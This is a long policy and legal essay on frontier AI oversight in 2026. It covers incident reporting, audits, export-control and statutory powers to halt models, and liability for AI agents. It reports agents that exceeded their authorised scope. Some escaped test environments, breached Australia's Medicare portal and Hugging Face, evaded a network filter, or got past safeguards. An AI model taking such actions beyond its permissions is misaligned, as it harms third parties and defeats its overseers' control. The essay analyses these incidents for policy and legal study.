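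Australia's data-breach scheme requires only the organisation that holds the data to notify, and only when personal information is involved. Services Australia could not have reported an intrusion it had not noticed, so no law clearly required OpenAI to tell Australia anything. Even if California or EU law had required a report, it would have gone to Californian or EU authorities. California's SB 53 lets officials pass incident reports to the Legislature, the Governor, the federal government and state agencies, but has no provision for warning a foreign government or the victim.

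A clear duty to tell the victim within 72 hours would have cut the 83 days by up to 26. Fifty-four days had passed before OpenAI documented the breach, and none of these laws sets a deadline for finding an incident. OpenAI attributed the remaining 29 days to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. Jason Kwon, the company's chief strategy officer, later conceded to a parliamentary inquiry that it is "better to inform even with partial information". He also agreed that Australia might never have discovered the breach without OpenAI's email.

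The government then added to the delay, which shows that a reporting law also needs an office that knows how to handle reports. OpenAI had written to an inbox for tip-offs from the public, and nobody noticed the message for almost 36 hours. Staff confirmed the flaw on 15 September and took the portal offline that evening. Australia's AI Safety Institute, which had opened early in 2026, heard nothing until 19 September. That day an aide to the responsible minister texted the agency's head of cybersecurity to suggest advising the institute, "as we will get asked when they were advised".

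The Australian government is considering mandatory reporting of AI-related cybersecurity incidents, and OpenAI says it would welcome the requirement. The Medicare breach was one of many incidents in which OpenAI's agents took actions their users did not intend. OpenAI has notified more than 100 organisations worldwide about such incidents and is using around 7,000 specialised chips to search about 50 petabytes of records for more. A regulator could not do this search without access to those records.

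### Promises and compulsory requests

The White House Accord is the closest thing the United States has to a national rule on audits. President Trump signed it on 29 September 2026 with the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google, Meta and the chipmaker Nvidia. The companies agreed to have internal and external auditors assess safety, according to an Associated Press report carried by WPXI. The AP's coverage at the signing also mentioned a board committee. The accord is voluntary, and Trump has described the approach as "self-policing". It sets no fine for companies that choose a lenient auditor or ignore critical findings.

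Anthropic and OpenAI have promised a more demanding arrangement, in which embedded evaluators from outside the company work inside it with continuing access to its systems and staff. Amodei made the commitment for Anthropic in September, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would match it. Embedded evaluators can see models in training and internal use, whereas an evaluator who visits before a release sees a finished model. No one outside OpenAI, including the Australian government, could have seen the agent at work during those earlier stages.

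During its 11 weeks inside Anthropic, METR could measure unreleased models, but Anthropic decided how much of METR's evidence the public could read. A pledge of this kind also doesn't require anyone to tell a government what the evaluators find, and the company can withdraw the pledge.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American consumer-protection and competition law, can order companies to file special reports. When it investigates possible violations, it can also demand documents, written answers and testimony. If a company refuses, the agency can ask a federal court to enforce the demand. An FTC official confirmed to Reuters on 30 September that the agency was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other laboratories.

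The FTC might also make the voluntary promises partly enforceable. A company that breaks a public commitment may have deceived its customers, which is illegal under the law the FTC enforces. Deception would be harder to prove for a promise made to the President than for one made in an advertisement. The FTC can look only for violations of the laws it enforces, and a training run can be dangerous without being unfair to consumers or competitors. The information it collects also usually stays confidential, so Congress and the public may learn very little from its inquiry.

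The European Commission has powers written specifically for AI, which it has been able to enforce against providers of general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. Its first information requests rest on Article 91 of the Act, which lets it demand a provider's documentation and any other information it needs to check compliance. If the answers are insufficient, Article 92 lets it evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and require access to the model through a software interface or to its source code. A provider that refuses, or sends incorrect or misleading answers, can be fined up to 3% of turnover, the same maximum as for breaking its main duties. These are the strongest inspection powers in any of the laws compared here, but the Commission has to know enough about what developers are doing to know what to ask for.

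When Democrats take over both houses of Congress in January, they will be able to issue subpoenas. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Democrats' oversight agenda includes companies' disclosure of safety incidents. It also describes a new draft of the FRONTIER Act, a federal bill that would expand incident reporting and require disclosures and audits for recursive self-improvement. Subpoenas could produce internal records within months, but only about things that a committee already suspects.

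### The government's own testers

Some governments can also test models themselves, including the United States through the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and Britain through its AI Security Institute. Both bodies depend on agreements with developers, since neither has a statutory right to see a model before release.

Giving government testers good access can produce results quickly. In 2025 OpenAI gave CAISI early access to ChatGPT Agent, which operates a computer for its user. CAISI's staff found two new security flaws that an attacker could combine to take over the systems the agent was using, and OpenAI said it fixed them within one business day. CAISI's testers had expertise that OpenAI lacked, and OpenAI wanted to make the product safe before customers used it. Developers have less reason to cooperate when a test might delay a release or reveal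 how fast their internal research is moving.

These institutes are small compared with the companies. The British institute reported a budget of about £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff in 2025. Congress allowed up to $10 million in 2024 to set up CAISI's predecessor. The EU AI Office said in 2025 that it had more than 125 employees, whose work also includes promoting AI research and adoption. At $500,000 a day, OpenAI's review of its own records would cost over $180 million a year, roughly twice the British institute's budget.

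More money would help evaluators with staff and computing, but they would still depend on the developer, which generally decides which version they test, how long they have and which internal records they read. Models may also behave differently when they are being tested. The agent in the Medicare case was running an internal evaluation when it attacked a real website, and OpenAI found out only by reviewing its logs. Inspectors need those logs as well as the model, and a right to them that continues even if their relationship with the developer deteriorates. Nat Purser of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, which wants audits for every frontier developer, told the Associated Press that oversight is becoming more difficult as models improve and that it is "getting harder to understand why they're doing what they're doing".

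### What developers want to keep secret

Developers have good reasons to withhold some of this information. A detailed account of how an agent broke into a server can help someone else do it. A description of the methods behind faster research could speed up competitors, which is how Sam McCandlish defended the redactions in METR's report. Each additional person with access to a laboratory's secrets gives spies another target, and a government agency that failed to notice an intruder in its own statistics portal may not be able to store those secrets safely.

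The state laws let developers redact published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. Developers must explain the redactions as far as those concerns allow and keep the originals for five years. Incident reports and summaries on internal use are exempt from public-records laws. The public instead gets an anonymised annual summary of incidents from each state, with the first due from California in January 2027, New York in 2028 and Illinois in 2029.

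Developers can more easily justify keeping secrets from the public than from the state. Governments already inspect nuclear plants and read drug companies' unpublished trial data under confidentiality rules, and a small team with security clearance could handle a laboratory's secrets under similar rules. Illinois could start by letting its officials read the unredacted audit. The developers' argument is also a weak reason for delay. OpenAI's first email to Services Australia described the flaw in a few sentences without revealing trade secrets, and the company could have sent it in August.

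## Who can order a dangerous system stopped

A government that learns of a dangerous model also needs a legal way to stop it, whether by blocking its release, withdrawing it from customers, ending the company's internal use of it, or halting a training run. Congress has written no law for any of these, and the EU's AI Act deals mainly with models on the market. In June 2026 the US government nevertheless used export-control law to force a company to withdraw two models.

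### The June order

On the evening of 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department barring all foreign nationals, including the company's own foreign employees, from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, its newest and most powerful models at the time. Anthropic could not reliably sort its customers by nationality, so within hours it switched off both models for everyone. The letter gave no details of the security concern, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

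*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) gives both sides' accounts of the dispute. Former White House AI czar David Sacks said a trusted partner had found a way around Fable's safeguards that could help make a cyber weapon work, and that Anthropic had refused to fix the flaw or pull the model. Anthropic said the technique was narrow and exposed a few minor, already known vulnerabilities that rival models could also find. The government published no technical finding, so outsiders could not tell who was right.

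Two weeks later, Commerce let a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers use Mythos 5 again, as Fortune (2026) reported. It lifted all the controls the following week, after Anthropic agreed to conditions that included proactively looking for security risks, according to the German broadcaster DW.

The Commerce Department had used an "is informed" letter, which privately tells one company that it needs a licence for a certain kind of export, effective immediately. Just Security notes that the department has sent such letters fairly regularly to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China. Sending one to control who may use an AI model was unprecedented, according to Bloomberg Law's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026).

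It is doubtful that a model's answer to a foreigner's question counts as an export. Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, thinks the government plausibly has authority, most clearly over a model's weights, which are the technology itself. But customers never receive the weights, and export law has not traditionally covered remote use of American software. In January the House passed a bill that would cover such use.

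Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* is more sceptical. The letter applied to every foreign national, but the rule it cited concerns military-intelligence users in particular countries. Under Commerce's own regulations, a "release" of technology must also reveal the technology, and a customer who types a question sees neither the weights nor the source code. Commerce could answer that rivals can copy a model's abilities by asking it huge numbers of questions. The essay replies that engineers can also laboriously reconstruct an ordinary program's source code from the version that a computer runs, yet the rules on releases to foreigners inside the United States exclude that version. If the analogy holds, at least the part of the order that covered foreigners inside the United States had no legal basis.

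The one lawsuit challenging the Commerce Department's order ended without a ruling on its legality. Legion LegalTech, an American customer, asked a federal court on 23 June to vacate the order, as The Next Web (2026) reported, but dropped the case once access returned, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*. Commerce could therefore issue another such order, and neither side could be sure of winning in court.

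Even under a lawful letter, American employees could have kept using both models inside the company, and an American team could have kept training the models' successor, because neither activity exports anything.

### What other existing law can do

California Insider describes an executive order that lets developers give federal officials access to a model for up to 30 days before its planned release. Participation is voluntary, so officials who found something alarming would have to persuade the company to wait or find another law that allows them to block the release.

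Courts can stop any of the four acts in principle, but someone has to sue and show that the company is breaking the law or is about to. To get a preliminary injunction, a plaintiff must usually show that it will probably win, that it will probably suffer irreparable harm without the order, and that fairness and the public interest favour granting it. In an emergency, a federal judge can issue a temporary restraining order within hours, without hearing the other side, for up to 14 days at first. Plaintiffs would have difficulty identifying a broken law, because training a dangerous model is not illegal in itself and the three state frontier laws rely on disclosure and fines.

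The International Emergency Economic Powers Act lets a President who has declared an emergency over a foreign threat block dealings in which foreigners have an interest. The Harvard Law Review essay says the Act reaches further than export law in some respects, since the Treasury's sanctions on Russia already cover certain cloud services. But Congress barred its use against "informational materials", which arguably include a model's answers, and the existing emergency order on foreign technology was meant for imports. The essay concludes that the Act would be an even weaker basis than export law. It gives the President almost no authority over a training run with no foreign customer, supplier or investor.

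The Defense Production Act is also a poor fit, because Congress wrote it to get things made. It lets the President allocate materials, services and facilities for national defence, and make companies put defence contracts first. President Biden used its information-gathering powers in 2023 to require reports on large training runs. A President might try to end a run by allocating the data centre to other work, but a court would probably ask what the defence programme needed the computers for. The Act's main powers also expire unless Congress renews them.

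The European Commission has a clearer power over models on the EU market. Under Article 93 of the AI Act, enforceable since August 2026, it can request that a provider restrict a general-purpose model's availability, withdraw it or recall it, where this is "necessary and appropriate". It can also request safety measures if an evaluation has raised a serious and substantiated concern about systemic risk. The AI Office may first open a structured dialogue with the provider, and the Commission can make the provider's commitments binding instead of issuing a request. A provider that ignores a request risks a fine of up to 3% of turnover. This process is useful for a problem that develops over months, but it was not designed to stop a system within days. It also hardly applies to a model that its developer never puts on the market.

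### The two bills

Two bills in Congress, both dated 23 July 2026, would create a power to halt frontier models. They will lapse unless they pass before the present Congress ends in early January, so their sponsors will probably have to reintroduce them.

The US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), H.R. 9925, would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict the development, deployment or internal use of a frontier model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". The risk must be present or impending, and the bill defines catastrophic risk much as the state laws do. Its main sponsors are Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026).

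The Secretary could issue a provisional order on a preliminary determination, and could skip advance notice if the danger was too imminent to allow it. The order would last at most 45 days. The company would have ten days to request a hearing, and the Secretary would have 30 days to hold it and decide. The Secretary would bear the burden of showing adequate evidence. A final order would require written findings and last 90 days, renewable on fresh findings. Violations would cost up to $10 million a day, and wilful violators could go to prison for up to ten years.

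An order would also cover later modifications of the model and new models trained largely on its outputs, so the bill deals with distillation better than the state laws do. An order could apply to a developer with no revenue. But the bill covers only models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and officials could raise that threshold but not lower it. They therefore could not use an order against a dangerous model trained with less compute, even in an emergency.

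The Secretary would learn of dangers through audits and reports. A developer with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years would need a yearly compliance audit. A developer with more than $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending would also have to hire a federally licensed verification body to judge whether its safeguards were good enough. If that body found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to tell the Secretary within 72 hours. The bill also makes theft of model weights and loss of control reportable even if nobody is hurt, which would close the worst gap in the state laws.

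In exchange, the bill would stop states from imposing their own duties in these areas. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office names the California, New York and Illinois laws as targets. Lau and colleagues, citing Politico, report that Trahan has since been rewriting the bill to override only weaker state laws. Obernolte has not agreed to the changes, and Trahan may go ahead without him.

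Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the other bill (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch*, 2026). The *AI Kill Switch Act* (US House of Representatives, 2026) would make companies keep a working way to cut off users, stop a model from running and shut it down. The Secretary of Homeland Security could order a company to use it, but only after a "covered incident". These include interference with a shutdown instruction, unintended conduct that kills at least ten people or does $100 million in economic damage, and a "loss-of-control scenario", in which a system pursues a goal that neither its developer nor its operator intended.

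That last category is so broad that many of 2026's agent incidents could qualify, but the bill excludes events during "structured testing". The Medicare breach happened during an internal evaluation, so OpenAI could argue that the exclusion applied, even though the website was real. The bill also covers only companies that sell access to their technology and earn at least $500 million a year from it, and it does not mention training runs.

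| | United States now | EU now | FRONTIER Act | AI Kill Switch Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Block a release | Voluntary review; injunction if the release would break a law | Commission may restrict availability | Yes, for imminent catastrophic risk | Only after an incident |
| Withdraw a released model | Export controls, on a disputed reading; injunction | Commission may request withdrawal or recall | Yes, on the same finding | Yes, after an incident |
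| Stop internal use | Injunction if the use breaks a law | Largely outside the Act | Yes, on the same finding | Doubtful for an unreleased model |
| Stop a training run | Injunction if the run breaks a law | Largely outside the Act | Yes, on the same finding | Not mentioned |

Under both bills, a company may release a model unless an official intervenes. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal's Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act would instead allow release only if the company takes part in a federal evaluation programme, according to Biometric Update. Other members of Congress want to ban superintelligence. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) reports support for frontier safety rules in both parties but predicts that divided government will make the scope and timing of any law uncertain.

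### The halts that companies chose

Apart from the June order, the notable halts of 2026 were voluntary. They included halts to training and internal use, the activities governments have the least power to stop.

OpenAI announced on 18 August that it had paused some reinforcement learning for two weeks, after its agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. It kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August. In September an agent in another training run got past a network filter and queried an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run and said it would pause all other training and evaluation of its most capable models, and any use of them with tools. On 28 September the *Wall Street Journal* reported that the company had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which in internal tests had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope.

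Anthropic said on 31 August that it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its riskier reinforcement-learning environments for several weeks. On 12 September Amodei published "We Must Pace the Frontier", which called for embedded evaluators, coordination between companies and cooperation between governments. Anthropic immediately committed only to the evaluators. In July, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies had already signed a statement urging the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for slowing automated AI development, according to the Office of Rep. Whitesides.

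The companies gave something up by pausing, so the pauses are better evidence of good faith than a promise would be. But most of them came after an agent had escaped its limits, and each company decided for itself how long to wait. OpenAI restarted its largest run on 28 August. It said it would end the September pause only when confident that it had additional safeguards, and no outsider has the power to review that judgement. The frontier laws also do not require it to announce a restart.

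A company can easily change its own commitment to pause, as Anthropic did in February 2026 when it rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy and dropped a pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Under the new version, it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. One argument for this change is that a careful company that stops alone may let a careless one take the lead. But the change also makes Anthropic least likely to stop when the race is closest. A government order that bound every developer would not have that weakness.

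### A 48-hour emergency

Suppose that on a Friday evening, engineers at an American developer discover that agents running on an unreleased model have broken into the control systems of several electricity companies and copied the model's weights to servers rented from a cloud company. An earlier version of the model is on sale, and the developer is using the agents to help train the next version. The engineers want to shut everything down, but the chief executive thinks they can fix the fault without losing the training run.

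California's SB 53 gives a frontier AI developer up to 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority about an imminent risk to life. If the developer tells the state's Office of Emergency Services, that office can pass the warning to the federal government, but SB 53 gives it no power to order the system stopped.

By Saturday night the Commerce Department could send an export-control letter about the version on sale, and the company would probably comply, as Anthropic did. The unreleased model would keep running for American staff, and the training run would continue. Government lawyers could ask a judge for a restraining order to stop both, but they would need to show that the company, not just its software, was breaking a law. A judge could sign a warrant to seize rented servers in the United States. If the agents had rented servers abroad, American officials would need foreign help.

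On Sunday the Commission could ask the company to withdraw the product in Europe, but the product would already be offline. By the time the 48 hours ended at six that evening, no official would have had a power designed to stop either the internal agents or the training.

The FRONTIER Act would fill most of that gap. The Secretary of Commerce could order all of it stopped on Saturday night without notice, because an attack on several power companies could plausibly kill more than 50 people. If the agents had broken into statistics portals instead, the Secretary would struggle to find that the attack could plausibly kill that many, even though the loss of control was just as complete. The verification body might not help, because its 72 hours would start only when it reached its own conclusion. The order would bind the developer and anyone who knowingly acted in concert with it, which may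 not include a cloud company that had unwittingly rented servers to the agents.

Under the AI Kill Switch Act, losing control of a system would be enough to justify an order to stop it, without a forecast of deaths. The company would also have shutdown mechanisms that had already been tested. But the order might apply only to the version on sale. A better law would allow a short pause at the Kill Switch Act's lower threshold, cover training and internal use as the FRONTIER Act does, and include an explicit power over the companies that host the computers.

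### Abuse and permanence

Opponents of such powers can also point to the June order. The government had tried earlier in the year to label Anthropic a "supply chain risk", and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the export letter. Rozenshtein notes that officials reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with comparable cyber abilities. A government that can shut down one company's best product on an unpublished finding can use that power to punish a critic or favour a rival. The R Street Institute, a think tank, also objects on practical grounds, arguing that export controls work only where there are physical chokepoints.

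But the government did all this without a statute for halting dangerous systems. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, calls the result a de facto licensing regime, improvised from powers not designed for frontier models and with no due process for the company. Anthropic itself said in its statement that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a transparent and fair statutory process. Officials would therefore still have this power without a new law, and a well-drafted law could limit how they use it.

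The FRONTIER Act includes safeguards, but it limits court review. Congress would receive each order within three days, and Commerce would have to publish final orders, with redactions. Each order would have to state the conditions for ending it. Until a final order was issued, courts could review a provisional order only on constitutional grounds. A mistaken order could thus stop a company for 45 days, slightly longer than the six-week delay that Amodei called "very substantial". Judges could overturn a final order only if it was arbitrary or unlawful, a standard that usually favours the government. Letting a judge review the evidence within the first week or two would do little harm in a true emergency, because the order could stay in force during the review.

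Expiry dates are a weak check if officials can renew an order without limit, as this bill allows. Presidents have kept renewing the emergency that Jimmy Carter declared over Iran in 1979. Requiring a vote of Congress after the second or third renewal would be a stronger check. The AI Kill Switch Act needs such a check more urgently, because its orders have no expiry date. A company could ask the Secretary to reconsider within 48 hours and could go to the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days, but the order would stay in force while the Secretary considered the request.

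Who makes the decision matters as much as the deadlines. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary would have to consult the new Under Secretary for AI Security but could overrule that official. The Secretary would need a technical assessment only if the department had published methods for making one, so a Secretary who published no methods could act without an assessment. The current Secretary is Howard Lutnick, who sent the June letter. The bill would bar all federal officials, including the President, from using any other route to restrict a model over an imminent catastrophic risk. That limit would be valuable, but an administration could try to avoid it by giving a different reason, such as foreign military intelligence, the subject of the rule the June letter cited.

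## Who answers when an AI agent breaks the law

On 11 July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face's systems. About 700 agents carried out some 17,000 actions in under two days. Nobody at OpenAI had told them to do it. Employees who did the same would have been criminal suspects, but in this case it is possible that nobody committed a crime.

Most serious crimes require both an act and a state of mind, such as intent or knowledge. An AI agent can perform the act, but the law does not recognise it as having a state of mind, and nobody can fine or imprison it. This causes little difficulty when a person tells an agent to steal, because the agent is a tool and the intent is the person's. It is harder to assign guilt when the agent steals as a short cut to an innocent goal. Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn’t Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026) describes the resulting gap as between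 "nobody meant to" and "real damage was done".

### Hacking without a hacker

The main federal hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, makes it a crime to intentionally access a computer without authorisation and obtain information from it. The agents had no authorisation, but a prosecutor would have to find a person who intended the access. OpenAI had put the agents in a test environment with a single controlled link to the outside, and they escaped through a flaw in that link.

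Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish (2026), three lawyers at Ballard Spahr, think the Act might still apply. In *AI Gone Rogue*, they point to a clause on recklessly causing damage and argue that it could be reckless to give a highly capable model hacking tasks when its safeguards have been deliberately reduced and it has some connection to the internet. However, the clause they quote applies to someone who "intentionally accesses a protected computer without authorization" and recklessly causes damage as a result, so the break-in itself must still be intentional.

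Their two precedents share a weakness because both involve software that the defendant deliberately sent into other people's machines, and nobody has shown that OpenAI meant its agents to leave the test. In 1991 an appeals court upheld the conviction of Robert Morris, whose self-copying program spread through university and military computers and did damage without further direction from him. In 2021 a court allowed a claim against Porsche over a remote software update that accidentally damaged a car's system.

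A second intrusion of this kind would be easier to prosecute. American courts can treat people as knowing a fact if they strongly suspected it and deliberately avoided confirming it. A developer that saw its agents escape once and then reran the test with less monitoring would be much closer to that standard. In June, President Trump ordered the Attorney General to prioritize cases against people who use AI for hacking, but his order cannot change what prosecutors have to prove.

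On 29 September, the non-profit Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST) filed the first lawsuit over the intrusion, suing OpenAI in San Francisco under California law. It wants a court order that would keep OpenAI's agents out of other people's computers and make the company change its development practices, according to The Pulse of NH's *OpenAI sued by safety group over autonomous hack of Hugging Face*. California's hacking law covers anyone who knowingly "causes" a computer to be accessed without permission, so LASST does not have to show that a person at OpenAI did the hacking.

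LASST also cites section 1714.46 of the state's Civil Code, in force since January 2026. It applies to defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system that allegedly harmed the plaintiff. According to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026), they cannot argue that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". The section removes that defense, but the plaintiff still has to prove the claim, including OpenAI's knowledge.

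LASST alleges that OpenAI knew hundreds of agents were out of control without proper safeguards, according to Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says*. Little public evidence supports this allegation. Independent researchers have linked OpenAI agents to a May attack on RubyGems, a software registry, but that does not show what the company knew in July. OpenAI did not document the June breach of Australia's Medicare portal until August.

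LASST may also have no right to sue, because it knows of no attack on its own systems. It is suing under California's unfair competition law, which requires a plaintiff to have lost money or property. LASST says it had to divert resources to educating regulators and the public about the incident. The state's Supreme Court accepted a similar argument from a doctors' association in 2023, although it did not count money spent on the lawsuit itself. Even if LASST can sue, OpenAI could argue that section 1714.46 concerns harm to the plaintiff, and that the agents harmed Hugging Face, not LASST. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit".

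Hugging Face would have a simpler case, but it has indicated that it will not sue, and in September Nvidia agreed to buy it. California Political Review's *Advocates sue OpenAI over Hugging Face hack under California anti-hacking law* (2026) reports that these events persuaded LASST's founder, Tyler Whitmer, that it was important that "somebody do it". Civil liability usually depends on a victim who wants to sue, and a technology company may have good commercial reasons not to sue one of the industry's largest developers.

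State officials can sue even when no victim is willing to. Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, has sued both OpenAI and Sam Altman personally, relying partly on consumer-protection law. He wants a court to bar OpenAI from developing new models without safeguards that a third party has approved.

### Carelessness, defects and employers

A negligence claim does not require intent. Aaron Rieke, a former Federal Trade Commission official, explained that it usually requires a duty of care, a failure to take reasonable precautions, a legally recognised injury, and a causal link between the failure and the injury (Keith, 2026, *Panel*).

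OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, so it could hardly call a break-in unforeseeable. It would probably argue that its precautions were reasonable by industry standards, and it could point out that Anthropic's models also entered the systems of three organisations during misconfigured tests. Chris Painter, METR's president, told senators that agents do too much, too fast, for humans to supervise in detail, so companies use AI systems to watch other AI systems (Krishnan, 2026, *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident*).

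Following industry custom is not a complete defence, but it may persuade a jury. O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI*, cite a study in which jurors cared more about how common a precaution was than about its cost or effectiveness. So if every laboratory isolates its tests badly, a jury may still see each one as reasonable.

Hugging Face could have more trouble proving a legally recognised injury. American courts often refuse negligence damages for financial loss when nobody is hurt and no property is damaged. The cost of investigating and cleaning up after an intrusion may fall under this rule, unless a court treats corrupted files as damaged property.

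In a product liability case, the plaintiff must show that the AI system is a product, that it was defective or lacked proper warnings, and that this caused the harm. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a federal court in Florida let product claims against a chatbot company go forward. A claim over Hugging Face would be harder because the agents ran mainly on an internal research model that OpenAI had not sold. The rule on purely financial loss also often limits product claims.

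Under agency law, an employer must pay for wrongs that employees commit in the course of their work, even if the employer chose and supervised them carefully. If the same rule applied to AI agents, OpenAI's precautions would be irrelevant. But the Restatement (Third) of Agency, an influential summary of American law, treats a computer program as its user's instrument and not as an agent in the legal sense.

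Dickinson Wright thinks that treating software as only an instrument hurts companies, because they cannot claim that their software was off on "a frolic of its own". It also helps them, because a plaintiff usually has to show that a person or company used the instrument wrongfully, which brings the case back to negligence.

Existing law works better when an AI agent makes a promise. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal held Air Canada liable for wrong information from its website chatbot. Under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which nearly every American state has adopted, a contract can bind a company even if its software made the deal and no human reviewed it.

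Developers are trying to pass the risk to their customers. One large AI provider's commercial terms make business customers "solely responsible" for the AI's mistakes, according to Dickinson Wright. Such a clause allocates liability between the provider and the customer, but it does not bind an outsider whose server the agent has broken into. That outsider could sue both.

### Europe's new product rules

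American courts are still working out whether software counts as a product, but the EU has settled the question. Its revised Product Liability Directive, which applies to products that go on the market after 9 December 2026, counts software as a product, including AI systems. The victim has to prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless.

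Proving a claim is also easier than under the old directive. A court can order the company to disclose evidence and presume a defect if the company refuses. It can also presume a defect or a causal link when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the victim shows that the defect or the link is likely. A company that substantially modifies a product counts as its manufacturer, so a firm that removes the safeguards from a published model and sells the result could be liable. Free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity is exempt.

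The directive would not have helped Hugging Face, because only natural persons can claim. It covers death, injury, damage to property and loss of data, but excludes property used only for work and data used for professional purposes. A family could claim if an agent deleted their photographs, but probably not if it sent their savings to the wrong account, since that loss would be purely financial. OpenAI would also have a defence for a research model it had never put on the market.

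In 2022 the European Commission proposed a second law, the AI Liability Directive, which would have helped people and companies suing for fault under national law. If a claimant proved that a developer or user had broken a relevant duty of care, a court could in some cases have presumed that the breach led to the AI system's output. Courts could also have ordered disclosure of evidence about high-risk systems.

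The European Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw its proposed AI Liability Directive because it saw no prospect of agreement. Businesses now depend on 27 sets of national rules on fault, often without the broad access to an opponent's documents that American courts allow. This lack of access is a serious gap because the opponent's logs may be the only proof of what an agent did and why.

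### Bills to close the intent gap

On 1 October, Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, announced the AI Agent Accountability Act. MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking* describes separate rules for operators, who run agents, and developers, who build them. An operator would be liable for knowingly running an agent that recklessly causes damage or loss through hacking. A developer would face civil and criminal liability for failing to provide reasonable safeguards when it knew or had reason to know that the agent could hack. The U.S. attorney general and state attorneys general could also sue to block violations.

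The developer rule would remove most of the difficulty in the Hugging Face case. OpenAI knew its models could hack because it was measuring how well they did it, so the main question at trial would be whether its safeguards were reasonable. But Murphy wants the heads of AI companies to face prison, and the rule's "had reason to know" standard is close to negligence. Criminal law seldom imprisons people for carelessness unless it is extreme.

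If "recklessly" in the operator rule describes the agent, a court would have to find a state of mind in software, which is the difficulty the bill is supposed to avoid. A better test would be whether the operator was reckless in letting the agent run.

Representative Lori Trahan's CLAIM Act would also allow lawsuits against operators and developers over hacking, according to Crowell & Moring. Neither bill would help much with an agent that commits ordinary fraud. The broader AI LEAD Act, which Hawley and Senator Dick Durbin introduced in 2025, would treat AI systems as products under federal law. According to Mondaq's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards For AI Systems*, people could sue developers for defective design, failure to warn, breach of an express warranty or strict liability. The bill would also stop developers from using their terms of service to waive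 users' rights or unreasonably limit their own liability.

### When the damage exceeds the company's assets

Even a perfect liability rule cannot make a company pay more than it has. Suppose a developer has assets of $20 billion and runs a system with a 0.1% chance each year of causing a $200 billion disaster. The expected harm is $200 million a year, but the company can lose only its assets. Let p be the yearly chance of the disaster, L the loss and A the company's assets. Its expected liability is then:

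p × min(L, A) = 0.001 × $20 billion = $20 million a year

A safeguard that removed the risk for $50 million a year would save society more than it cost, but shareholders would lose money on it. If victims could prove their case only half the time, the company's expected liability would fall to $10 million. Managers may care about their reputations and their own safety, but the threat of damages would give them much too little reason to pay for the safeguard.

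The legal scholar Gabriel Weil has proposed using punitive damages to make companies pay for the risk of disasters too large for them to compensate. Suppose the carelessness in the example also causes one minor incident every ten years on average. An extra $1.8 billion in damages for each incident, which the company could afford, would raise its expected liability by $180 million a year, to the full $200 million. But the US Supreme Court has said that punitive damages of more than nine times the victim's loss will rarely be constitutional, so an incident that cost its victim $10 million would support only about $90 million.

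Compulsory insurance is another remedy. If the developer had to insure against the whole $200 billion, an insurer that understood the risk would charge at least $200 million a year, and the $50 million safeguard would pay for itself. But insurers have almost no data on AI disasters, and a loss of this size could bankrupt them. O'Keefe and colleagues also note in their workshop report that insurance does not seem to have improved security practices in the similar field of cybersecurity.

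The panel that Keith covered discussed copying the Price-Anderson Act, the American law on nuclear accidents. Operators must carry about $500 million of private insurance for each large reactor. If an accident costs more, the operators of all the reactors contribute, which brings the total available to roughly $16 billion. Liability is capped at that amount, and Congress decides how to handle any remaining loss.

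Such a pool would give each AI developer a financial reason to worry about its rivals' safety. But there are more than 90 American reactors and only a handful of frontier AI developers. If six developers promised $10 billion each, the pool would cover less than a third of the $200 billion loss. A cap on liability would also weaken deterrence. This is less of a problem for nuclear power because federal inspectors can shut an unsafe plant before it causes an accident.

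### Agents that use the law and make it

The Hugging Face agents were already subjects of law in Kolt's practical sense, because they did things that would be legal wrongs if people did them. Doctrines such as intent assume a human mind, so courts will have to adapt them or look for fault in the people and companies behind the agent.

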